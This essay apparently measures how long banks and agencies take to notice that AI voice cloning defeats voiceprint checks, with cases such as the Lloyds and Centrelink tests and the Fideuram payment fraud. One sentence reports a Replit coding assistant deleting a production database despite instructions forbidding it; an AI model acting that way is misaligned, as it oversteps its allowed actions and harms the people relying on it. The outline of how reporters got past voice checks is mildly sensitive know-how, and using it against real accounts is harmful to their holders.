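# How long institutions take to notice what AI can do

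## What the lag is and how it can be dated

Institutions rely on checks to detect fake or dangerous people, documents and orders. A bank may compare a caller's voice with a recording, and a university may treat a competent essay as proof that a student understood the course. Once AI can produce the voice or the essay, the check stops working, but the institution often keeps using it for months or years. For many checks, the public record contains enough dates to estimate this lag at least roughly.

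In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint, a stored pattern of a customer's voice, as proof of identity. He said AI had "fully defeated" this method (Fortune, 2025).

### Five dates and three lags

Five dates matter, and a month is precise enough for all of them.

- Laboratory demonstration: researchers first show that a system can do the thing at all.
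- Availability: people without special skill can get the capability cheaply.
- Public warning: someone outside the institution says openly that the capability defeats the check.
- Acknowledgement: the institution itself first says so, in a statement, a rule or a standard.
- Withdrawal: the institution stops relying on the check.

Laboratory demonstration and availability need separate dates because an ordinary fraudster cannot use a system that a company keeps to itself. A lag measured from the demonstration would include months when institutions' checks still worked against nearly everyone. Altman touched on this gap at the same conference. Axios, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI "fraud crisis" targeting consumer accounts*, quoted him as saying that other people had been trying to tell the public that "just because we're not releasing the technology doesn't mean it doesn't exist." His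 remark counts as a public warning but not as an acknowledgment by the banks, because he does not run their checks.

The recognition lag runs from availability to acknowledgement, and the response lag from acknowledgement to withdrawal. Exposure time is the sum of the two.

In an invented example, cheap software that defeats an institution's check appears in January 2022, the institution acknowledges this in September 2024, and it drops the check in March 2026. The recognition lag is 32 months, the response lag is 18, and the exposure time is 50. Reporting the two lags separately is useful because an institution that acknowledged the problem after 5 months and then took 45 to replace the check would have the same exposure time, but would have learned nothing new from further warnings. The date of the first public warning divides the recognition lag further. If that warning came in February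 2023, when a journalist beat the check on camera, then nobody had said anything in public for the first 13 of the 32 months. During the other 19, the institution missed the warning, disbelieved it or kept quiet.

### The older distinction in economics

Economists have long split delays in this way. Milton Friedman, in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), divided the total lag in any action against an economic disturbance into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective* uses the terms "recognition lag" and "implementation lag", and the latter corresponds to the response lag here. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?* uses "inside lag" for the time between a shock and the policy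 response, which is close to exposure time. The delay before a policy takes effect, called the impact lag, has no counterpart here, since exposure through a check ends when the institution stops relying on that check. This avoids a difficulty, because the impact lag is ambiguous and may be two lags, according to Econlib.

Friedman also noticed that the recognition lag can be negative if policymakers forecast the trouble and act before it arrives, though he thought forecasters' record was too poor to count on this. A bank would likewise have a negative recognition lag, and no exposure, if it had announced in 2020 that its voice-matching check would soon be worthless and dropped it before convincing voice clones became cheap.

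Lumen Learning's text notes that economic indicators often conflict while events are under way, and that telling an expansion from a contraction is much easier a few years later. Availability dates are likewise easier to set in hindsight. Someone setting a date in 2026 knows which of several impressive demonstrations turned out to matter, but the security team of 2022 did not. A long recognition lag therefore measures delay, and showing negligence takes a further argument.

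Estimates of a lag are hard to compare when they start and end at different events, as they often do in medicine. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on how long health research takes to reach patients, and found few of them comparable for this reason. Three papers arrived at the often repeated figure of 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process, and one got the figure by adding averages from separate studies. Lags also varied widely within a single part of the process. For UK guidelines, the time from a paper's publication to its use in a guideline had a median of 8 years and a range of roughly 0 to 49.

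### Dating availability

Nobody can say when AI became able to do X without specifying a success rate, a cost and a level of skill.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, shows how much the success rate matters. Its main measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. METR assumes that the success rate on a task of length *t* is

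1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for length, the horizon at success rate *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at little more than one. So the sentence "this model can do an eight-hour task" was true of Opus 4.6 at one success rate and badly wrong at another.

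The success rate that matters depends on who is using the capability. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR pointed out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. An attacker can often manage with far less, because an attacker can try again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the rules for identity checks on federal systems. Under its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a biometric system, such as one that recognises faces or fingerprints, may let a user fail five times in a row before it must impose a delay. If the tries were independent, a fake that passed one time in five would get through at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

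Cost matters because an attack that costs more than an account holds doesn't threaten that account. "Cheap" therefore means cheap relative to the value of whatever the check protects.

Skill is harder, because the word covers both what a model can do and what a beginner can do with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades tasks by the human experience they would normally require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models progressing from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, which need less than a year of experience, to expert-level ones in 2025, which typically need ten years or more. These grades measure the model's ability but don't establish what a beginner can do with the model, which is what availability depends on.

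Two biology studies from February 2026 show how much results from computer tasks and laboratory work can differ. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based problems from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where the models helped novices with cell culture. But participants both with and without access to the models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the researchers concluded that strong scores on knowledge tests may overstate practical help at the bench. Someone who dated "AI helps novices do biology" from the computer tasks would choose an earlier month than someone who waited for laboratory results.

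Measurement is also getting harder. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In a November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the skills models need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. METR skips some models and publishes results for others well after it starts testing them. A published result therefore shows that a capability existed by that month, but it may have appeared earlier. The same is true of the first documented fraud or the first journalist's test. Recognition lags measured from such events will tend to be too short.

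### Dating acknowledgement: belief and practice

Nobody can observe what an institution believes. The available evidence is its official statements, marketing text, standards and survey answers, and each kind shows something slightly different.

An official statement comes closest to the definition of acknowledgement, because it has a date and someone is accountable for it. It may still come long after the institution privately knew, since few institutions are eager to announce that a security measure has failed. Marketing text is weaker evidence, because a web page assuring customers that a check is secure shows what the institution was willing to claim that month, or perhaps only that nobody had updated the page.

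Standards are precisely worded but hard to date. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) includes the sentence "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." It appears among the rules on detecting fakes presented to a sensor, which suggests that forgery is the reason. NIST published a first draft of the guidelines in December 2022, a second in August 2024 and the final text in July 2025. The acknowledgement date for a rule in such a document can therefore shift by as much as 31 months, depending on whether one uses the first draft or the final text. The final text is safer evidence of what an institution has committed itself to, while the first draft containing the rule is a better guide to what its staff already thought. Any comparison between cases has to use the same kind of date throughout.

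A standard also does not change practice by itself. NIST wrote the guidelines for people who deal with government information systems, so a private bank did not have to act on the sentence about voice. Even organisations that specialise in compliance took time. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, released its criteria for the new authentication volume almost a year after NIST finished it, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

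Researchers can use surveys to ask about belief directly. In an experiment summarised by Harvard Business School, Zoë Cullen and colleagues used the Bank of Italy's business survey to ask roughly 3,000 Italian firms what they believed about their competitors' adoption of advanced technologies. They then tested whether correcting mistaken beliefs changed the firms' own investment plans. The design is useful here because it measures belief and action separately.

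Surveys also show that an institution may not have a single belief to measure. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in US higher education, surveyed nearly 2,000 staff in 2026. Times Higher Education reported that 94% of them used AI tools for work and 46% knew of no institutional policy on that use. Among executive leaders, who would be expected to write such a policy, 38% knew of none. A university like this could have a computing department that understood the technology in 2023 and rules that still took no account of it in 2026. Because acknowledgement means a statement by the institution, its date is based on the rules rather than on what the best-informed employee knew.

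So an institution that still uses a defeated check may know that it has been defeated, and NIST's requirements even provide for such use. They define a category of "restricted authenticators", methods that NIST considers less secure but still necessary for some public services. The only one at present is the telephone network, when used to send login codes and the like. An organisation that uses it must assess and accept the risk, acknowledge that the risk will probably grow, offer users an alternative, tell them about the weakness and plan how to replace it. An outsider who saw only the text message with the code could not tell whether the organisation had done all this or had never thought about the risk.

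Dropping a check also doesn't prove that an institution noticed what AI can do, since it may have dropped the check because the supplier raised its price. If the institution makes no statement, the withdrawal date can establish how long the check was exposed, but not how much of that time passed before the institution noticed.

### Checks still in use

Many defeated checks have no withdrawal date because institutions still use them. Suppose the invented institution had acknowledged the problem in September 2024 but was still using the check in December 2026. Its response lag would be at least 27 months and its exposure time at least 59 months. If it had still not acknowledged the problem by then, its recognition lag would be at least 59 months and its response lag would not have begun.

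Leaving such cases out of an average until they finish biases the result, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. METR describes the same problem in its own data in its January note. It times people on tasks to estimate how long the tasks take, and it left failed attempts out of those estimates. If it had treated a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours, its task lengths would have come out longer.

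In an invented example, three institutions have exposure times of 20 months, 30 months and at least 59 months, the last because its case is still open. The average is 25 months if the open case is left out and at least 36 if it is included at its minimum. The median is 30 months however long the third institution takes, so it is the better summary when a few cases are still open. If more than half are open, even the median may be only a minimum.

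### The opposite error

Institutions can also believe that AI is more capable than it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists deployments that went wrong after the systems had looked capable in internal assessments. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave them illegal advice, and a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The problem persists in newer systems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, all fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

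A public warning can come too early to mark the start of a lag. An institution that ignored a warning in 2019 about something that became cheap only in 2023 was right for four years, and its recognition lag starts in 2023. A collection of defeated checks also includes only cases in which institutions underestimated AI. It can show how late they were in those cases, but not whether they underestimate AI more often than they overestimate it.

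## Voice recognition as a password at banks and tax offices

At the Federal Reserve, Altman complained about voice recognition, which banks and government offices had been using to check callers' identities for about a decade. Reporters began fooling it with free AI software in February 2023 and published their results, so the institutions had plenty of warning, but at least four of them were still using it in 2026.

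### How a voice becomes a password

The check is a form of speaker verification, which tests who is speaking. Speech recognition, used in dictation software, works out what the speaker said. A customer first has to enrol. At Centrelink, the Australian welfare service, a caller enters a customer number and says "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. A caller without a PIN then waits for staff to confirm the enrolment, according to *Create your voiceprint*, a guide from Services Australia, which runs Centrelink.

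Software reduces the recordings to a voiceprint. Australian Government Architecture's *Services Australia voice biometric solution*, an entry in a government catalogue of IT systems, describes the voiceprint as a mathematical model derived from spectrogram analysis. A spectrogram shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) analyses up to 120 characteristics of a voice, including pitch and tone, according to its *Voice authentication* page, last updated in June 2021.

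On each later call the customer says the phrase again. The software measures the same characteristics, compares them with the stored voiceprint and produces a similarity score *s*. The operator has chosen a threshold *τ*, and the system accepts the caller if

*s* ≥ *τ*.

Two recordings of the same person never match exactly, because of things like colds and noisy phone lines, so the threshold *τ* has to allow for some variation. A false rejection occurs when a genuine customer scores below *τ*, and a false acceptance occurs when an impostor scores *τ* or higher. (A match is the positive result in speaker verification, so a false rejection is a false negative and a false acceptance is a false positive.) Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers.

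Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more genuine customers. In an invented example, genuine customers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, while strangers' scores have a mean of 40 and the same spread. With the threshold at 60, about 2.3% of customers fail and 2.3% of strangers pass. At 65, only 0.6% of strangers pass, but 6.7% of customers fail. Operators have a reason to keep customer failures rare, since each one sends a caller to a human being. About 1% of customers cannot authenticate on a typical system, according to iTnews' *Centrelink boosts self-service with voice biometrics*.

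The threshold works in this example because customers and strangers score so differently. Voice cloning, in which software speaks any text in a person's voice after processing a sample, removes most of that difference. If clones of a customer have a mean score of 75 and the same spread, 93% of them pass at a threshold of 60. If the operator raised the threshold to 95, only 2.3% of clones would pass, but 93% of genuine customers would fail. A perfect clone would pass as often as the customer at any threshold.

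Banks advertised the check by comparing the voice to a fingerprint and telling customers that nobody else had the same one. Each voice may well be unique, but the check is secure only if nobody else can produce the sound of the customer's voice, and a clone reproduces that sound. People also leave samples of their speech all over the internet, and a customer whose voice has been copied can't replace it the way they would a stolen password.

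Some of the precautions around voice checks work better against recordings than against cloned voices. On its *Voice ID* page for customers, Lloyds Bank promises never to phone them and ask them to repeat the passphrase, "My voice is my password". This guards against a fraudster who needs a recording of those words, but cloning software can speak words the customer never recorded. Lloyds also advises people who use speech synthesisers not to enrol, because some synthesisers share a voice.

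Suppliers have added a second test, often called a spoofing countermeasure, which checks for signs that a machine produced the speech. Nearly all the protection against a good clone comes from this test rather than from the voice comparison.

### Adoption and HSBC's fraud figures

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) introduced voiceprints in 2014. Callers could say a passphrase instead of giving a date of birth, an address or a password, as The Conversation's *You’re the voice* explained at the time. More than 30,000 people enrolled within a fortnight, according to Biometric Update's *More than 30,000 Australians registered voiceprints with ATO in biometric authentication rollout*, which quoted a senior tax official on how much time regular callers would save. By early 2018, the tax office had 3.4 million voiceprints and the average inquiry was 48 seconds shorter, according to Biometric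 Update's *Australian Tax Office has collected 3.4 million voiceprints as government embraces biometrics*.

Services Australia reached 1.2 million voiceprints in March 2020, according to iTnews' *Services Australia's voice biometrics library passes 1.2 million*. Three years later, the agency had 3.8 million and the ATO had more than 7.1 million, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*, which also reports that 56,000 calls to Services Australia used voice verification each working day in 2021–22.

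Banks first used voiceprints for wealthy clients, and the practice had become popular by the mid-2010s, according to Fortune. In February 2016 HSBC announced voice or fingerprint services for more than 15 million customers, and by 2017 Barclays was also using voice recognition in place of telephone passwords, as Computer Weekly's *HSBC voice authentication tricked by twins* reported. HSBC's Voice ID had about half a million users in 2017 and 2.8 million active users by May 2021, far fewer than the rollout was meant to reach.

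In a press release that month, HSBC UK (2021) credited Voice ID with keeping almost £249 million of customers' money from telephone fraudsters in a year, and said the rate of attempted fraud had halved. It also said the system had identified over 43,000 fraudulent calls and protected £981 million since its launch.

The system probably caught many thieves, but it is hard to tell how much money it saved. The totals since launch work out at about £23,000 a call, which looks more like the balance of an account than the amount a thief would have stolen, though HSBC does not explain its calculation. The halving is also hard to interpret. HSBC describes it in one place as a fall in attempted fraud and in another as a fall in reported fraud, and it compares two years in which Voice ID was already running. Enrolment was growing by about 14,000 customers a week, and this and the pandemic may each account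 for some of the fall.

Most of the fraudsters behind these figures presumably spoke in their own voices. HSBC told customers in the same release that fraudsters "can't replicate someone's voice". It also compared new calls with a library of known fraudsters' voiceprints, which works only while fraudsters use their own voices.

### Reporters and researchers beat the check

HSBC already had some reason to doubt its claim. In May 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons opened an HSBC account and enrolled in Voice ID, and his twin brother Joe got into the account by imitating him. According to Computer Weekly, Joe succeeded on the eighth try and could then see account details and move money between accounts, but not withdraw any. Computer Weekly describes the twins as identical, but IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother* calls them non-identical, which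 would make the result worse for HSBC. The bank answered that twins have similar voiceprints and that the technology had proved more secure than PINs, passwords and memorable phrases.

Joe Simmons's success showed that a good mimic could meet HSBC's threshold and that the bank allowed a caller at least eight tries. He used no AI, so his success does not mark the start of the lag.

The first well-known test with a cloned voice came in February 2023. A journalist recorded about five minutes of his own speech, uploaded it to a free service from the AI company ElevenLabs, and used the result to enter his own account at Lloyds Bank. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* reports that most of the other services he had tried could not handle his British accent. The Lloyds system rejected the clone several times before he improved it enough to pass, and he also had to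 give his date of birth. Once in, he could see balances and a list of recent transactions.

In March, Guardian Australia repeated the exercise on the Centrelink account of its journalist Nick Evershed, using four minutes of audio. According to YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*, an intruder would also need the customer's reference number, which is not public but appears on the government's letters to that customer. The check protected payment records, bank details and the ability to order replacement concession cards. In April, a Wall Street Journal reporter used the same voice service as Vice to get past the voice check on her credit card.

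None of these reports gives a success rate. Vice mentions several failures without counting them. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* pointed out that the Guardian did not disclose how many attempts Evershed made. Failures are also probably underreported, since a reporter whose clone failed everywhere would have had a much weaker story.

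Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, attacked voice authentication systems that had countermeasures against spoofing. *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* (University of Waterloo, 2023) reports that they fooled some of the less sophisticated systems 99% of the time within six tries. If the tries were independent, each had a slightly better than even chance of success. Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre system, was harder to fool. The university reported that a single four-second attack on it succeeded 10% of the time, rising to over 40% in less than thirty seconds. Repetition alone could account for the rise, since five independent tries at 10% would give a 41% chance of at least one success.

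A later BBC test is closer to what a criminal would have to do. In Shari Vahl's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, an expert cloned Vahl's voice from a radio interview instead of a recording made for the test. The clone passed the voice checks at Santander and Halifax, first through studio speakers and then through an ordinary iPad at home. Vahl was calling from her registered phone number, though, and she notes that a criminal would have had to steal the phone and keep it unlocked.

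February 2023 is the best estimate of when this capability became available, though the true date may be a little earlier. The Vice reporter used ElevenLabs without paying or proving his identity. He needed persistence, but no training in audio engineering. A fraudster who can call back after a failed attempt doesn't need a high success rate.

### Replies from the institutions and advice from outside

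Lloyds told Vice that it knew about synthetic voices and was deploying countermeasures, but had not seen anyone use one to defraud its customers. It was confident that Voice ID was more secure than "traditional knowledge-based authentication methods", meaning PINs, passwords and security questions. Halifax, part of the same banking group, later sent Vahl a nearly identical statement. Santander told her that it had also seen no fraud from voice ID.

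Services Australia conceded less. Its spokesman Hank Jongen responded to the Guardian's test by calling voice recognition a "highly secure authentication method", YourLifeChoices reported. He added that the agency continually looked for threats and applied extra checks when a customer's use of the system seemed unusual.

In the United States, Senator Sherrod Brown, then chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in May 2023 to six of the largest banks that offered voice authentication. In his letter to TD Bank (Senate Banking Committee, 2023), he cited the tests by Vice, the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal, as well as the BBC twins. Brown asked when the bank had introduced the service, what customers could access after passing the check, whose software it used, how often it reviewed the tools and what it was doing specifically about AI. He gave the bank two weeks to reply.

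Brown and three colleagues on the Senate Banking Committee summed up the answers in a July letter to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. They concluded that the banks had no "uniform and robust approach" to detecting and preventing AI-driven threats, and that this left consumers vulnerable. They asked the bureau to review the risks and act under its existing powers. The letter does not identify which banks answered well or badly, so it supports a judgement only on the six as a group. In February, the CFPB had told Vice that companies would answer for "shoddy practices" whatever technology they used, but did not say whether voice authentication was one.

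In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model it had first developed in late 2022 that could imitate a speaker from a single 15-second sample. It had limited the custom voices to a small group of partners because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) recommended phasing out voice-based authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. OpenAI listed this among its goals again later that year in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*.

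In July 2025, Altman repeated advice that his company had published 16 months earlier. He was speaking to hundreds of regulators and bank executives, according to *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, replied that this "might be something we can think about partnering on."

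Altman also has a commercial interest here. He co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, a rival identity check that scans people's irises to establish that each is a distinct human being. That business would benefit if older identity checks failed, which is a reason for some caution about the word "fully" in his claim that AI had fully defeated the voiceprint. There is less reason to doubt his advice to stop relying on voiceprints, because a security specialist had already given Vice the same advice in 2023.

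### The case for keeping voice recognition

The banks mainly argue that voice recognition is better than what it replaced, which is the right comparison. A customer who declines to enrol at Lloyds or the ATO has to answer security questions, and thieves can find many of the answers in stolen databases. One breach can expose thousands of customers, while someone cloning voices needs a sample of each victim's speech. Vice itself concluded in its article that most consumers, though perhaps not public figures, were probably better off with voice recognition because synthetic voice fraud was rare at the time. Kassis agrees that voice authentication is better than no additional security.

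This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. It depends on cloning a voice being harder than stealing the answers to security questions, and cloning has been getting easier. The Vice reporter used five minutes of speech, and a year later OpenAI needed only 15 seconds. Security questions are also not the only alternative to voice recognition. Lloyds and Services Australia both have apps and online accounts, and Rachel Tobac, the security specialist who spoke to Vice, recommended that organisations move to multi-factor authentication, which combines different kinds of proof. A bank has to offer something over the phone to customers who can't manage an app, but an institution could keep a weaker check for those customers without inviting millions of others to enrol in it.

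Banks also stress that voice is only one layer of security. How much this helps depends on the other layers. A date of birth adds little, because so many people can find it out. A registered phone adds a good deal more, but in that case the phone is providing most of the protection and it becomes less clear what the voice check contributes. Banks can also demand further proof before a payment leaves the account, and no reporter showed that a clone could send money to a stranger. Even so, Vahl had recently spoken to a woman whom a criminal had deceived by posing as her bank. The woman trusted him because he knew about her transactions, which is the kind of information that a caller who has passed the voice check can obtain. (Fraudsters can also try a cloned voice on bank staff, a separate problem from fooling the software.)

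Software that detects cloned voices could in principle keep voice checks secure. Biometric Update reported that Nuance, which supplied the Australian system, claimed to detect synthetic speech with 86% to 99% accuracy. If a detector misses 14% of clones and a caller has five independent tries, at least one clone gets past it 53% of the time. With a 1% miss rate, the figure is about 5%. Repeated tries with the same clone are unlikely to be independent, so the real figures could be lower. Detectors can also flag genuine callers by mistake. An error rate of 1% would have sent about 560 genuine Services Australia customers a day to a member of staff in 2021–22.

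The Waterloo results are a reason not to rely on detectors, because Kassis and Hengartner designed their attack to get past them. Suppliers may have improved their detectors since 2023, but cloning software has improved too. If a bank tells customers that its detector works but doesn't publish error rates, they can't judge the claim.

Lloyds and Santander said they had seen no such fraud. Their statement deserves some weight, because customers who lose money complain, and the bank can then check the recording of the call. But the banks would miss intrusions in which no money was taken. When a cloned voice passes the check, the bank records a successful login by the customer, and if the intruder only looked at a balance, the customer may see nothing to complain about.

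### Still in use in 2026

Exposure can be estimated with some confidence for four institutions. The table counts it from February 2023 to the latest month with evidence that the institution was using voice recognition, so each figure is a minimum.

| Institution | Latest evidence of use | Position on clones or mimics | Exposure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds Bank and Bank of Scotland | Lloyds Bank page, live in November 2026 | Aware of the threat, confident in the check (2023) | at least 45 months |
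| Services Australia | Services Australia page, updated November 2026 | System can tell impostors and recordings (2026) | at least 45 months |
| NatWest | Identity Week report on a change in May 2026 | None in that report | at least 39 months |
| Australian Taxation Office | ATO notice, January 2026 | "Very difficult" to mimic (2021) | at least 35 months |

In November 2026 Lloyds Bank was still telling customers that nobody else could access their account information by voice, though the page with this claim may have been out of date.

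That excuse is harder to make for Services Australia. In March 2023 it assured customers on its website that the system could tell when someone was pretending to be them or using a recording. The November 2026 version repeats this claim in slightly different words, so somebody had edited the passage without removing the claim. Services Australia has also come to rely more heavily on voice. According to its page *When you call*, updated on 30 November 2026, it has abolished the six-digit PIN for automated telephone services to protect customers' personal information. Customers now need a voiceprint to use the automated line, and those who decline have to prove their identity to a member of staff on every call.

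The ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026) covers consent, storage and deletion, and makes no comparable claim. Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution*, a catalogue entry still online in July 2026, says the system reduces the risk of unauthorised access and identity theft.

NatWest changed its legal basis for using biometric data, such as voice or facial recognition, from customers' consent to "legitimate interests" on 20 May 2026, Identity Week reported. Under data protection law, the new basis rests on the organisation's own need for the data. NatWest gave security and fraud prevention as its reasons and said the technology would work as before. The change suggests that the bank was not about to abandon biometric checks, but it covers faces as well as voices and does not show how heavily NatWest relied on either.

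None of the four is known to have said that cloning defeats its check, so by the definition used here, all four recognition lags are still open and no response lag has begun. Lloyds is a possible exception, because it told Vice in the month cloning became available that it knew about synthetic voices. If that counts as acknowledgement, its recognition lag was zero and the whole 45 months is response lag. It seems better not to count it, because Lloyds was describing a threat it thought it could handle. But counting it may better reflect what happened inside the bank, where managers seem to have known about cloning from the start and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Another demonstration by a journalist would probably not change that judgement, but a large loss might.

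Outside bodies moved sooner. OpenAI's advice came 13 months after the technology became available. NIST's ban on voice comparison in its identity guidelines came after 29 months, counting from the final text of July 2025. If the first draft of December 2022 already contained the ban, NIST acted two months before the technology was available. Neither document was binding on British banks or Australian agencies.

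It is unclear whether HSBC, Barclays, Santander, Halifax and the American banks still used voice verification in late 2026. Chase, TD Bank and Wells Fargo were promoting it in February 2023, and Santander and Halifax were using it when Vahl called. In October 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026) reported on the countermeasures that banks in Italy were using against cloned voices. No withdrawal date is confirmed for any bank named here. Some may have stopped without an announcement, since a bank can delete the web page and go back to asking for a PIN. Institutions that still advertise the check are much easier to find, so the four in the table may be slower than average.

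## Payment approvals and identity checks that trust a familiar voice or face

When a company approves a large payment, it often relies on an employee to recognise a colleague on the phone or on a screen. On a bank's telephone line, software compares the caller's voice with a stored pattern. The company's check has no such software, so it can't be made stricter by raising the threshold for a match. Banks use a related check when someone applies for an account online and sends a selfie or a short video. Both checks assume that a familiar voice or a live face proves who somebody is.

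### Three days at Fideuram

Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, manages about €450 billion. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how fraudsters robbed the bank, based on a seizure decree from the Court of Milan.

On 23 February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to be Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The number was different from the one Molesini had for Messina, but the tone was familiar. The sender said that Intesa was urgently buying a foreign bank and that the money had to pass through Fideuram to keep the deal secret.

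A man then contacted Molesini, posing as a real lawyer at A&O Shearman, an international law firm. He asked for a signature on a confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney, apparently signed by Intesa's top managers, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's headed paper. Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised his voice on the phone, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). Two unnamed sources gave a similar account in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), and said the callers had used AI to copy the voice. Neither report explains how anyone established this, so voice cloning is likely but not certain.

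Meanwhile, someone posing as the chief executive sent Fideuram's head of finance and treasury a WhatsApp message saying that Molesini would soon ask for urgent and confidential transfers. When Molesini did ask, the request seemed to confirm the message.

This last step got the fraudsters past the control that should have been hardest to beat. Requiring a second person to act on a payment helps only if that person has independent reasons to believe the payment is genuine. Suppose a story fools each of two people one time in ten. It will fool both one time in a hundred if they judge independently, but one time in ten if the second accepts whatever the first confirms. At Fideuram, the fraudsters had persuaded both men, and each man's belief reinforced the other's.

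Nobody seems to have checked the unfamiliar number or the documents through a separate channel. The real lawyer knew nothing about the deal, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), so a call to his office would probably have ended the fraud. It is unclear whether Fideuram's rules required such a call.

The first payment, €4.98 million, went to a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI on the day of the first message. Six more followed on 24 February, also to Portuguese companies. On 25 February, four payments totalling €42.565 million went to an account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong. The eleven transfers came to €95.18 million, so the six on 24 February totalled about €47.6 million.

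Accounts differ on who raised the alarm. Reuters and il Giornale credit Fideuram, but according to Williams, Banco BPI told Fideuram on 25 February that the payments looked suspicious, and Fideuram's internal checks then exposed the fraud. If Williams is right, the first effective check was at a bank that received the money, where staff had not heard a familiar voice and could judge only the payments themselves.

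### What Fideuram lost and when the public found out

The best estimate of the loss is €39.5 million. Fideuram got back all the money sent to Hong Kong, and another €13.1 million is frozen at Banco BPI, so it has recovered or blocked about 58% of the total. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same loss and the same dates.

Several other reports put the missing money at €36 million. Reuters reports that €95 million was stolen, about €53 million was recovered and €36 million is missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. il Giornale says "at least" €36 million is missing, which is compatible with the higher figure. Fideuram's accounts for the first half of 2026 include a €38 million charge outside ordinary operations, compared with zero a year earlier. Zazoom's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), a summary of a report in the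 newspaper La Verità, links this charge to the fraud.

Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons. He is not under investigation. The public learned of the fraud on 25 September, seven months after the last transfer, when the newspaper Corriere della Sera reported it.

Other banks could have used the information sooner. In May a manager at another bank authorised about €24 million after a similar deception, according to Zazoom's *Non solo Fideuram* (2026), which summarises a report in Il Fatto Quotidiano. A third, smaller bank authorised about €2 million. La Stampa identifies the two banks as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. They recovered nearly all the money, and investigators have not linked the three cases. Fideuram had reasons to stay silent, including embarrassment and the fact that criminal investigators were still trying to recover its money. It may also have warned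 other banks privately. But a manager relying on the newspapers in May could not have known that the same kind of deception had just fooled the chairman of a large bank.

Fideuram and Intesa declined to comment to Reuters. Fideuram's half-year report mentions growing operational risks connected with fraud, but that is too general to count as acknowledging that a familiar voice no longer proves who is speaking. Fideuram's recognition lag therefore has no end date yet.

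### Earlier cases and what they could have taught

The fraud on Fideuram followed at least two well-publicised cases of the same kind. In the United Arab Emirates, fraudsters used an AI-generated voice to pose as a senior executive and persuaded a bank manager to approve a $35 million transfer, according to *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026). The manager noticed nothing wrong, despite having spoken to the real executive before. The paper dates the fraud to October 2021, but the transfer probably happened earlier, because that is the month of the Forbes report the paper cites, which describes what the police had found.

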